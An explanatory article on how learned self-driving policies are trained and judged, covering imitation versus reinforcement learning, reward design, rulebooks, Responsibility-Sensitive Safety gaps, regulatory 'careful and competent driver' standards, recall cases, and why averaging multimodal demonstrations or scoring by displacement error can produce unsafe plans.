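# Defining correct behaviour for learned driving policies: weak rewards, weak demonstrations and many acceptable answers

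## What a driving policy learns from

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car that decides how the car moves. In a learned system, it is a neural network that takes in camera images, the car's speed and the route to follow, and outputs either a driving action, such as a steering angle and an amount of braking, or a planned path. Engineers train the network by adjusting its internal numbers (the parameters) until its outputs are good, instead of writing the driving rules themselves. Training requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad, which is harder to get for driving than for chess or theorem proving.

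Many current policies plan a trajectory, which is a path with its timing, usually given as positions over the next few seconds. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The policy turns images into a list of positions and headings, and a simple controller converts the list into control commands. The car carries out only the first command, then the policy plans again from the new view. The logged trajectory is the one the car drove while its sensors recorded the scene.

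Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. To get past the van, the policy has to steer into the opposite lane for a few seconds. It can stop and wait for the other car to go by, slow down early so that the gap opens just as it arrives, or pull out at once if the other car is far enough away. The situation is common enough that ScenarioRunner, the scenario library of the driving simulator CARLA, includes it as a stock test called ParkedObstacleTwoWays.

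### Copying, and trial with reward

One way to teach the policy what to do behind the van is to have it copy people. Copying starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert's driving that serve as training examples. Suppose a human driver once came up behind such a van, waited four seconds for the oncoming car, and pulled round. For each tenth of a second, the recording pairs what the cameras captured with where the driver went next. Behaviour cloning is supervised training on those pairs: the network outputs a trajectory for each observation, a loss function measures how far it lies from the driver's, and an optimiser changes the parameters a little to shrink the difference. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the aim as finding the parameters θ that minimise

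(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ)),

where s is a situation from the recordings, a is what the expert did in it, f is the policy's output, ℓ is the loss and M is the number of pairs.

No term in that formula stands for a collision, a traffic law or the reason the driver waited. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) makes the same point formally, positing a reward function that measures safety, progress and comfort but is not directly accessible in imitation learning, so the policy has only the expert's actions to learn from. This is also the method's attraction, because nobody has to write down what good driving is. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, credit imitation with avoiding explicit reward engineering and using data efficiently early in training. Rowe and colleagues describe behaviour cloning of human driving logs as still the dominant way to train end-to-end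 models, which go straight from sensor data to a plan.

The other way is reinforcement learning. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and at each time step a program computes a number, the reward, for what just happened. The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive, and training makes actions that led to high returns more likely. For example, the policy can learn to pass a van without being shown how. In some attempts it pulls out too early and hits the oncoming car, and in others it sits behind the van until time runs out. Over many attempts, its parameters shift towards timings that score well.

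The policy's behaviour depends on what the reward counts. A sparse reward is zero almost all the time. Santana's example gives +100 for finding the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle. Under that reward, a drive that reaches the goal returns 100 whether the car waits behind the van or forces the oncoming driver to brake hard. The signal is even weaker when the reward is far in the future, because designers usually multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, an arrival bonus of 100 that is one minute away adds only about 0.24 to the return at the moment the car pulls up behind the van.

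A dense reward gives informative feedback at nearly every step. It might add points for progress along the route and subtract points for a short time-to-collision with the oncoming car (the seconds left until contact if neither car changes speed or course). *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the usual terms as progress, lane keeping, collision avoidance and passenger comfort. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) classes lane geometry, infractions and time-to-collision as sources of dense rewards, and route completion and collision-free overtaking as sparse objectives. Dense rewards make learning faster and steadier, but somebody has to choose every term and its weight. If the penalty for leaving the lane is large enough, the best-scoring behaviour is to stay behind the van indefinitely.

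### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two quite different ways to test whether a policy that has learned to plan can also drive. An open-loop test compares a planned trajectory with a recording, and the policy's actions don't affect what happens next. If the policy plans to pull out one second before the human driver did, the test measures the distance between the two trajectories and moves on to the next recorded frame, where the car is wherever the human put it. The policy's plan is never carried out, so the oncoming car doesn't have to react to the earlier move.

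In a closed-loop test, the policy drives in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. If it pulls out a second early, it is in the opposite lane with a car coming, and its next plan has to start from there. Small errors can also compound. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slight drift from the lane centre that grows until the car leaves the road. *Learned urban driving* (2019), from Wayve, a British company that builds learned driving systems, described open-loop measures as poor indicators of closed-loop performance.

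The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" also apply to training. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses "open-loop" for learning passively from an expert's states and actions, as behaviour cloning does, and treats reinforcement learning as the most popular form of closed-loop training. An engineer can train a policy in open loop and test it in closed loop.

### Results that a program can check

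Reinforcement learning is easier when a program can check whether the result is right, as it can in chess by applying the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Its only reward was a score of −1, 0 or +1 at the end of each game, and it overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training.

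Proofs allow the same approach once they are in a language that a computer can check. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, presented AlphaProof, which learned to write proofs in the formal mathematics software Lean. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) reports that it performed at silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds code that must pass tests and factual questions that a database can answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, says this kind of training teaches judgment against a program, whereas supervised training on examples teaches form. The check accepts any win or valid proof, even if a strong player or a mathematician would have reached it differently.

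Part of driving can be checked in this way. A simulator can determine exactly whether the car arrived and whether it hit anything. Winning is the whole aim of chess, but these two facts leave out much of what matters in driving. One car might wait for the oncoming driver and then pass the van smoothly. Another might make the oncoming driver brake hard. A third might stay behind the van for a minute after the road has cleared, with a queue forming behind it, and a fourth might pass so close that the delivery driver could not have opened the door. All four arrive without hitting anything. As Yang and colleagues note, the question in many scenes is which of several feasible trajectories is more appropriate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that even where a program can verify an output, the resulting reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

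### How rare a crash signal is

Suppose an engineer trained a policy on crashes alone. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency, estimates 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle-miles, or one per 533,000 miles. Rounded to 500,000 miles, that distance takes about 16,700 hours to drive at 30 mph, or 60 million seconds. A policy that makes ten decisions a second would make about 600 million decisions for each crash.

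The assumed speed is realistic. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), US drivers averaged 31.1 miles and 60.4 minutes behind the wheel per day in 2024, or about 31 mph. At that daily distance, one person needs about 44 years to drive 500,000 miles.

The choice of crash figure matters more. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so a car is in a crash more often than the number of crashes suggests, and some minor crashes are never reported to police. The number unreported is uncertain. A telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010 found that about 30 per cent of crashes were unreported, which would put the 2024 total near 8.8 million. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates 13.1 million crashes involving 23.3 million vehicles. The table uses the same 30 mph and ten decisions a second for each way of counting.

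| Event | Vehicle-miles per event | Decisions per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 533,000 | 640 million |
| One vehicle's involvement in a police-reported crash | 301,000 | 360 million |
| One vehicle's involvement in any crash, on the NSC estimate | 141,000 | 170 million |
| Fatal crash | 91 million | 109 billion |

Even by the most generous count, a driving policy gets one signal in 170 million decisions, whereas a chess program gets a result after some dozens of moves. A crash is also a crude signal, because it does not identify whether the mistake was pulling out from behind the van or failing to brake two seconds later.

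These rates are for cars that humans drive, so they make the problem look worse than it is at the start of training. An untrained policy in a simulator repeatedly crashes within seconds and learns from it. This signal becomes scarcer as the policy improves, and is scarcest when the policy is about as safe as a person and its remaining faults are subtle. Simulators also run faster than real traffic. Gigapixel, the simulator that Rowe and colleagues built, runs about 50,000 agent steps a second on one graphics processor, so 600 million steps would take a little over three hours, not counting the time needed to run a large policy at every step. But reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps, and at the average human rate a billion steps would contain fewer than two crashes. Engineers can stage hazardous scenes in a simulator to raise that number, but they can't do this on real roads.

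### Why plentiful recordings do not settle it

Examples of good driving, unlike crashes, are plentiful. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024) estimates that 258 million people in the United States drove 2.74 trillion miles over 95 billion hours in 2023. Most of that driving was acceptable, at least in that nobody crashed. People also seem to learn to drive quickly. Wayve puts typical driver training at only about 30 hours. It would therefore seem that a company could train a driving policy just by fitting cameras to a great many cars and copying what their drivers do.

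Copying can partly teach a policy to drive. Wayve trained its 2019 system on 30 hours of recorded driving, about as much as a learner gets, and tested it over 35 km on two urban routes that were absent from the training data. Wayve did not consider the result close to human performance, and attributed the human advantage to the 16 or 17 years of visual experience a learner driver brings to the first lesson. But a teenager in the passenger seat who watches an instructor wait behind the van also knows what a collision is and can see why the instructor is waiting. Behaviour cloning gives the policy only the positions. A four-second wait fits both "let the oncoming car go first" and "wait four seconds behind any van", and the two rules have the same loss on that one recording.

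More recordings of the same kind help less than one might expect. Competent drivers rarely pull out too early, so their recordings seldom show how to get back behind the van afterwards. The recordings also contain very few crashes. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, trained the policy in *Imitation Is Not Enough* on over 100,000 miles of urban driving. At one reported crash per 500,000 miles, a dataset of that size would contain about 0.2 crashes on average.

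The Waymo researchers write that rewards are difficult to design and that imitation gives a policy no explicit knowledge of what good driving is. A policy that learns by trial lacks frequent, accurate feedback on how well it is driving between departure and arrival. Demonstrations don't show a policy why the recorded response was acceptable, what else would have been, or how to recover from a mistake. According to Yang and colleagues, the common practice is to begin with imitation for basic competence and then refine the policy with another source of supervision, such as a stronger teacher policy, comparisons between trajectories or a reward.

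## Stating what good driving is

Somebody has to decide what the car should do before an engineer can write a reward or set a pass mark. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for existing definitions to build on and found very few. None of the industry's safety standards, such as ISO 26262, defines safe driving in a form that a reward could use. Progress has no standard definition. Comfort has one, but it measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine and depends on the passenger's age and height, so it is of little use for a taxi, whose passengers change often.

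### What counts, and for whom

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes that may contribute to the value of a drive: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last includes pollution and effects on other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and the public body that maintains the road.

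The list of attributes is hard to shorten because each one identifies bad behaviour that the others miss. For example, a reward that counts progress but not passenger experience permits hard acceleration and late braking. Leaving an attribute out gives it a weight of zero, so the policy will sacrifice it for any gain in the others, however small.

The people affected also weigh the attributes differently. A passenger who is late for a train wants the car to pull out now. The oncoming driver doesn't want to brake for it, and the delivery driver wants room to open the door. The taxi company earns more if each trip is short, while a regulator cares how often cars across the whole fleet break the law or hurt someone. Passengers differ among themselves too, which matters when a company asks people to rate driving.

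Knox and colleagues add that the right weights vary between manufacturers, and between regions for the same car. A designer can write a separate reward for each manufacturer or region, or one reward that takes these as inputs. Either way, someone must still decide whose weights to use. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one set of weights serves the people concerned better than another.

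### Three attributes written out

Knox and colleagues then tried to turn three of the attributes into terms that a program could add up: progress, lawfulness and passenger experience. Progress looks the easiest. If d(t) is the length of route remaining at time step t, and d(0) is the length of the whole route, the progress made in one step is

(d(t−1) − d(t)) / d(0).

Over a completed trip these fractions add up to 1. A taxi service that always stops exactly halfway therefore scores 0.5 on every trip. A second service that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off scores 1 on the completed trips and 0 on the others, which also averages 0.5. The formula rates the two services as equal, but Knox and colleagues, like most people, would much rather use the second, because a passenger whose ride is cancelled is still at home and can call another taxi.

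The formula goes wrong because it gives every metre the same value. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is generally worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination. Suppose that staying at home is worth 0, arriving is worth 1 and being left halfway is worth −1. The first service now averages −1 and the second 0.5, so they are at least ranked correctly. But these values depend on the errand. A passenger going to a pharmacy loses far more by not arriving if they need urgent medicine than if they want a snack, and the car usually lacks that information. Rewarding only arrival would also separate the two services, but it would treat a drop-off one street short of the pharmacy like a drop-off on a motorway, and it would make the reward sparse again.

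The obvious measure of lawfulness is the penalty for each offence. Penalties include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison, with no agreed way to convert between them. They also leave out harm to others, and if the designer adds that harm, the collision term may already include some of it. The designer would also need to encode every region's traffic laws and penalties. Even with a perfect encoding, a policy that maximises return would break the law whenever the fine was small enough and the time saved large enough. Before choosing any weight, the designer therefore has to decide whether to treat breaking the law as a penalty that other benefits can outweigh or to treat the law as a limit that they cannot.

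Passenger experience is hard to measure for a different reason. Many people have felt a moment of fear when a driver braked later than they would have, even though the driver had seen the hazard all along. A collision term does not measure that fear. A survey after each ride might, but self-reports are biased and passengers may tire of answering. Knox and colleagues suggest observing passengers' behaviour instead, such as whether they use the service again. That signal arrives days later and reflects the fare and the waiting time as well as the driving.

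A designer who has all the terms still has to combine them. The usual method is a weighted sum, which lets a large enough gain on one attribute make up for a loss on any other. Knox and colleagues note that a weighted sum may be the wrong form, for instance if a drive succeeds only when the car arrives *and* hits nothing. They also consider expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, the figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving one minute is worth about 33 cents. That would justify pulling out from behind the van a minute sooner only if doing so added less than about a 1 in 35 million chance of a death, before counting injuries, damage or fright. The calculation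 is consistent, but its result depends on the prices being right, and a car cannot directly measure a probability that small.

### What the law supplies

Lawmakers have mostly defined the standard by comparison with a good human driver. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, but the Act gives no figure for either.

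The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026), which closed on 9 September. The draft proposes that vehicles should drive as well as careful and competent drivers, but need not drive better. The department argues that this standard is already higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It also found no definition of a higher standard. Several respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought the proposed standard too low, given what the vehicles should be able to do.

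That call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. People mostly answered with lists of behaviours, and the department built its ten draft principles on them. A self-driving vehicle should:

- follow traffic law and the Highway Code
- keep control of the vehicle at all times
- predict, detect and respond to hazards
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
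- improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
- interact safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones
- interact safely with emergency services
- operate only within its design limits
- suit the territory where it drives.

The tenth principle also covers human driving data used in safety assessments. The drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules, so a company can't meet the condition by recording whoever happens to be driving. The department considered including passenger wellbeing in the principles but left it to other parts of the regulations.

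Some respondents wanted a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined, partly because crashes are too rare, which also makes them a poor training signal. Small early fleets won't drive far enough to give a statistically sound result, and any result would arrive after the government had authorised the vehicle. Police collision records also vary in quality between areas.

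The United Nations is close to adopting a similar standard for a much larger group of countries. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN forum for vehicle regulations had approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules are not yet in force, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that draft Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months, by the end of January 2027. As the Department for Transport quotes it, the regulation requires, as a general concept, safety at least equivalent to "that of a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must support this with a safety case (a structured argument with evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk) and an audited system for managing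 safety.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to this wording in an early-2026 draft of a parallel UN text. It complained that the draft did not define the human baseline or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. It also objected to a flat requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It opposed a similarly flat requirement to comply with traffic rules because American traffic laws differ from place to place and often call for judgement. The complaint about measurement is fair, although carmakers have an obvious interest in avoiding rules they might fail. Their preferred test, the absence of unreasonable risk, has the same weakness, because somebody still has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

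Proposed guidance on the UN rules would let manufacturers decide much of what counts as competent and careful driving. According to the summary in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the term "competent and careful driver". They might compare the driving system with a model of a reference driver or with a list of behaviours, and the guidance does not treat either approach as better.

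Regulators have set numerical standards for some narrow situations. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger when another car cuts in and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. An engineer can use these figures to calculate which cut-ins a system should handle without a collision. Covering ordinary traffic law requires many more criteria. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) describes a Chinese method for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules, which divides driving into 12 core tasks and uses 398 evaluation criteria.

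### What a programmer still has to decide

The delivery van example shows how much these standards leave open. Suppose the road has double white lines in the middle, and the one nearer the car is solid. Drivers in Britain normally must not cross it, but the Highway Code lets them do so to pass a stationary vehicle, if necessary and "provided the road is clear". A careful and competent driver applies that rule without much thought, but a programmer has to decide how long a van must stand still before it counts as stationary, and whether passing is "necessary" after five seconds or only after fifty. "Clear" might mean that no car is visible, or that any visible car is far enough away not to need to slow down. If it is acceptable for the oncoming driver to slow a little, the programmer has to specify how much.

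The draft principles conflict here. Predictable behaviour favours a prompt, decisive move, while care for vulnerable road users favours a slow pass with plenty of room, which keeps the car in the opposite lane for longer. The principles don't rank these aims or set a trade-off between them. That is reasonable in a document that officials will use to judge a finished vehicle, since they can look at what it did and form a view. But a training program has to give every drive a numerical score, including drives that no official will see.

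### Ranking the rules

One way to avoid choosing weights is to rank the rules by importance. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), at the self-driving company nuTonomy, set out this approach in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events breaks the rule, with 0 for no violation. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

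Here are three plans for the van, with invented but plausible scores on four rules. All the rules count violations, so lower is better.

| Plan | Collisions | Times another driver must brake hard | Seconds in the opposite lane | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait for the oncoming car, then pass | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Pull out at once | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

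The best plan depends on the order of the rules, even when the scores stay the same. If the rules are ranked in column order, the best plan is to stay behind the van, because four seconds in the opposite lane counts as worse than any amount of delay. If delay ranks above lane-keeping, the best plan is to wait and then pass. If delay also ranks above hard braking, the best plan is to pull out at once.

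The advantage of ranking the rules over using a weighted sum is that no amount of saved time can make up for a collision. Lawyers and regulators can also read and dispute the ranking. Censi and colleagues don't require a complete ranking, so a company can leave two rules unranked until it has reason to decide between them.

Strict priority also has a problem. The order that gives the sensible answer above ranks delay over lane-keeping, so the car would also cross the line to save half a second behind a slow cyclist. The natural fix is to count delay only after, say, ten seconds behind a stationary obstacle. The problem is worse at the top of the list. If the first rule measures the *probability* of a collision, staying parked always ranks above driving, because any movement adds some risk and no lower rule can compensate for it. The designer has to add a threshold below which a risk counts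 as zero. A rulebook therefore replaces weights with an order and a set of thresholds, which people can also disagree about.

### Computing a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes one part of careful driving and makes it exact. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its best-known rule concerns the gap behind another car. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car doesn't respond at first, and in the worst case is still accelerating. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest starting gap that prevents contact:

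d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's. The response time is ρ, and a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at c or less. The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

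Take two cars at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s², the formula gives

20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Now suppose the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and leave everything else alone:

10 + 0.25 + 21²/12 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

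The road and the speeds are the same in both cases, but the gap is 2.8 seconds under the first set of assumptions and 1.1 seconds under the second. The two-second gap that the Highway Code recommends on faster roads would be 40 metres, which is dangerous under the first set and safe under the second.

Once the inputs are chosen, the arithmetic gives a single answer, so any disagreement is about the inputs. A car can brake at 6 m/s² on dry tarmac but not on ice. A computer can respond faster than a person, but its response time has to include the time needed to confirm what its sensors detect. Assuming that the front car can brake harder makes the gap longer, and with c at 10 m/s², the first answer rises to 61.5 metres. Long gaps are also hard to keep in busy traffic, because other drivers move into a 56-metre gap and the car then has to drop back again. Choosing these values means deciding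 how much care is enough, which the legal standards also leave open.

RSS has further rules for cutting in, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. If every road user followed the rules, and the assumptions about braking and response held, there would provably be no collisions. This is a strong safety result, but it doesn't cover whether the car should pass the van at all, or how the ride should feel. A program could create a dense reward by computing the safe distance at every time step and penalising any shortfall, but Abouelazm and colleagues found no leading reinforcement learning method that had built RSS into its reward.

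### Three cases from the road

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could roll through stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA (22V-037), the car could continue at up to 5.6 mph through a junction where every approach had a stop sign if it had detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature and removed it with a software update.

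Many human drivers also fail to stop fully at an empty junction, and a reward based on collisions, time and comfort would favour this, since a full stop takes a few seconds and appears to bring no benefit. The law still requires the stop, and one good reason is that it gives a driver who has missed a cyclist a second chance to look. We can learn from this case about stating the standard, but little about training, because engineers wrote the behaviour as a feature with explicit limits and no network learned it from human recordings. A network trained on ordinary drivers might well learn it, though.

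Waymo's recall of December 2025 concerned a rule that is clearly written and leaves little room for custom. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that cars which were stopped or stopping for such a bus would, in certain circumstances, set off again too early. The error was in how long the cars stayed stopped, so a reward or test that checked only for stopping would have missed it. The report also mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Not obstructing others is a sensible aim in most traffic, but it can conflict with a duty to stay stopped. The defect description does not attribute the early starts to training, a hand-written rule or a particular reward, so we can't tell from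 this case whether better demonstrations would have prevented them.

The third case began in spring 2026, when Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. NHTSA listed 3,871 vehicles in the recall that followed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes, which may have acted separately or together: the cars put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or they did not recognise the construction zone. The first is a ranking mistake, like putting two rules in the wrong order in a rulebook. The second is a perception failure, which even a perfect statement of what to do in closed lanes would not fix.

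On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and because the pattern had persisted despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The DMV called this an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo complied and also paused its freeway rides in other states.

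A construction closure makes a previously legal lane illegal, so recordings from ordinary days would show competent people driving in it at full speed. This is a reason to suspect that copying alone would handle closures badly, but it does not show that copying caused these incidents. The spring recall left two explanations open, and the DMV's reported reasons do not include a technical cause for the November incidents. The order also followed a separate incident on Highway 280, which Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes as a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all the vehicles behind them. The lanes ahead are empty and look safe to enter, so a driver has to understand that the police have cleared them on purpose.

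## Labelling a scene that has several acceptable responses

Even if waiting behind the van and passing it before the oncoming car arrives would both be good driving, a recording of the scene contains only the one the driver chose. Researchers call behaviour multimodal when a scene has several distinct acceptable responses. (In "multimodal language model", the word refers to images and text instead.) If training treats the recorded response as the only right answer, the network can learn to do something that no driver did.

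### Why the average of good answers can be a bad one

Few scenes occur twice, but a large dataset contains many that the network represents similarly and so maps to similar outputs. Let A be the driver's action in such a scene, which varies between recordings, and let y be the network's single output. Training on squared error moves y towards the value that minimises the average of (A − y)².

To find that value, let m be the mean of A. Since A − y = (A − m) + (m − y),

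E[(A − y)²] = E[(A − m)²] + 2(m − y)·E[A − m] + (m − y)².

The middle term is zero, because A − m averages zero. The first term is the spread of the drivers' choices, which the network can't change. The last term is smallest when y = m, so the best output is the conditional mean, the average of what drivers did given what the network observes. Squared errors add up over the coordinates of a trajectory, so the same holds for every coordinate at every time step.

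Bishop (1994) explains in *Mixture Density Networks* that a neural network trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the correct values for an input, and that this average need not be correct itself.

For example, suppose a box has fallen into the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the drivers pass with the centre of the car 1.5 m to the left of the box's centre, and half pass 1.5 m to the right. The mean offset is zero, so a car that follows the mean hits the box. Passing 1.5 m to the left would be safe, but its average squared error is 4.5 (half of 0² plus half of 3²), while the error for driving into the box is only 2.25 (1.5²).

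A car that follows the drivers' mean offset can still hit the box when most of them pass on the same side. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the box is 1 m wide, the car needs an offset of at least 1.4 m to clear it. With 70 per cent of drivers going left, the mean is only 0.6 m left. The mean would clear the box only if about 97 per cent went left.

Averaging also goes wrong with timing. Suppose a car approaches a wide junction at 8 m/s, with the give-way line 8 m ahead, and a crossing car will reach a point 20 m ahead in four seconds. Half the drivers go through the gap at a steady 8 m/s and pass that point after 2.5 seconds. The other half brake and stop at the line after two seconds. From then on, the mean trajectory continues through the junction at 4 m/s and reaches the crossing point at the four-second mark, at the same moment as the other car.

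Many planners train on absolute error instead, which is smallest at the median. If drivers split evenly around the box, every offset from 1.5 m left to 1.5 m right has the same average error of 1.5 m, so the loss doesn't penalise hitting the box any more than passing it. If 70 per cent go left, the median is a safe 1.5 m left, but the network doesn't learn the right-hand pass, which it might need when something blocks the left.

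### Why distance from the recording is a poor test

The most common open-loop measure has a related fault. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the planned and logged positions:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

where p(t) is the planned position at time t, q(t) is the logged position and T is the number of times compared. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s with the box 20 m ahead, and the logged driver passed on the left, with offsets of 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 and 0 m after one, two, three and four seconds. Here are three other plans:

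| Plan | ADE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the right, as a mirror image of the log | 1.5 m | Clears the box |
| Brake evenly and stop 5 m before the box | 12.2 m | Stops safely |
| Pass on the left with only 60 per cent of the logged offset | 0.3 m | Hits the box |

The plan that hits the box has by far the best ADE. Stopping has the worst, because the logged car keeps moving and the distance to it grows every second.

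Researchers at Waymo found that ADE also ranks real planners differently from human judgement. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) compared 19 entries to a public contest on rare and difficult scenes, using ADE and a score based on trajectories that people had graded. The two scores were only mildly positively correlated. One planner, WayNet, had an ADE of 2.8, among the best, but a lower human-based score than most. Another, HMVLM, had a worse ADE than many entries but a human-based score near the top. A team choosing a planner by ADE could therefore pick one that the raters' grades would place below most others, though this doesn't prove that the human-based score is right.

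### Giving the network room for several answers

One remedy is to have the network output a probability distribution instead of a single action. In the mixture density network that *Mixture Density Networks* introduced, the distribution is a weighted sum of simple ones, usually bell curves:

p(a | s) = Σ π(k) · N(a; μ(k), σ(k)²).

For each situation s, the network outputs the centre μ, width σ and weight π of every curve k, and the weights add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density at the recorded action. For the box, the best single bell curve is centred on the box with a width of 1.5 m, and its loss is 1.82. Two curves centred 1.5 m to either side, each with a width of 0.2 m and a weight of 0.5, give a loss of almost 0. Training therefore favours the two curves, which put almost no probability on hitting the box. To get a single action, the car must choose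 one of the curves, because the mean of the whole mixture is at the box.

Some planners output a set of complete trajectories without a probability formula. Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, trained a planner called DrivoR with a winner-takes-all loss, which measures only the distance from the log to the closest trajectory in the set:

loss = min over i of |τ(i) − τ(log)|.

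If one trajectory starts slightly to the left, training on recordings of left-hand passes moves it further left without changing the others, so another trajectory can learn the right-hand pass. A separate part of the network, the scorer, then picks the one to drive.

Kirby and colleagues tested DrivoR on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes. A program simulates each plan among the logged traffic and applies rules on safety, progress and comfort to give it a score out of 100, called PDMS. DrivoR scored 80.1 with one trajectory, 87.6 with 8 and 90.0 with 64, with no further gain at 128. Having several trajectories clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from the scorer that chooses among them, because it learned to predict the same rule-based scores that the benchmark uses. The scorer cannot improve the result when there is only one trajectory.

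### Scoring a fixed list of trajectories

Another remedy is to have the network choose a trajectory from a list, called a vocabulary. Engineers build the list by grouping recorded trajectories into clusters and keeping one representative of each. For every new scene, the network scores each entry and the car follows the one with the highest score. The network has to pick one entry, so it can't average a path to the left with a path to the right.

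*SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gets training labels for a whole list from one recording. It measures the squared distance d from each entry to the logged trajectory, then gives the entry a target probability proportional to exp(−λd), where λ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. For example, a list might have three entries, with λ = 1 and distance measured only as the car draws level with the box. If the logged driver went left, d is 0 for the left pass, 2.25 for driving straight into the box and 9 for the right pass. The target probabilities are about 90 per cent, 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent, so the collision gets over 800 times the probability of the safe pass on the right.

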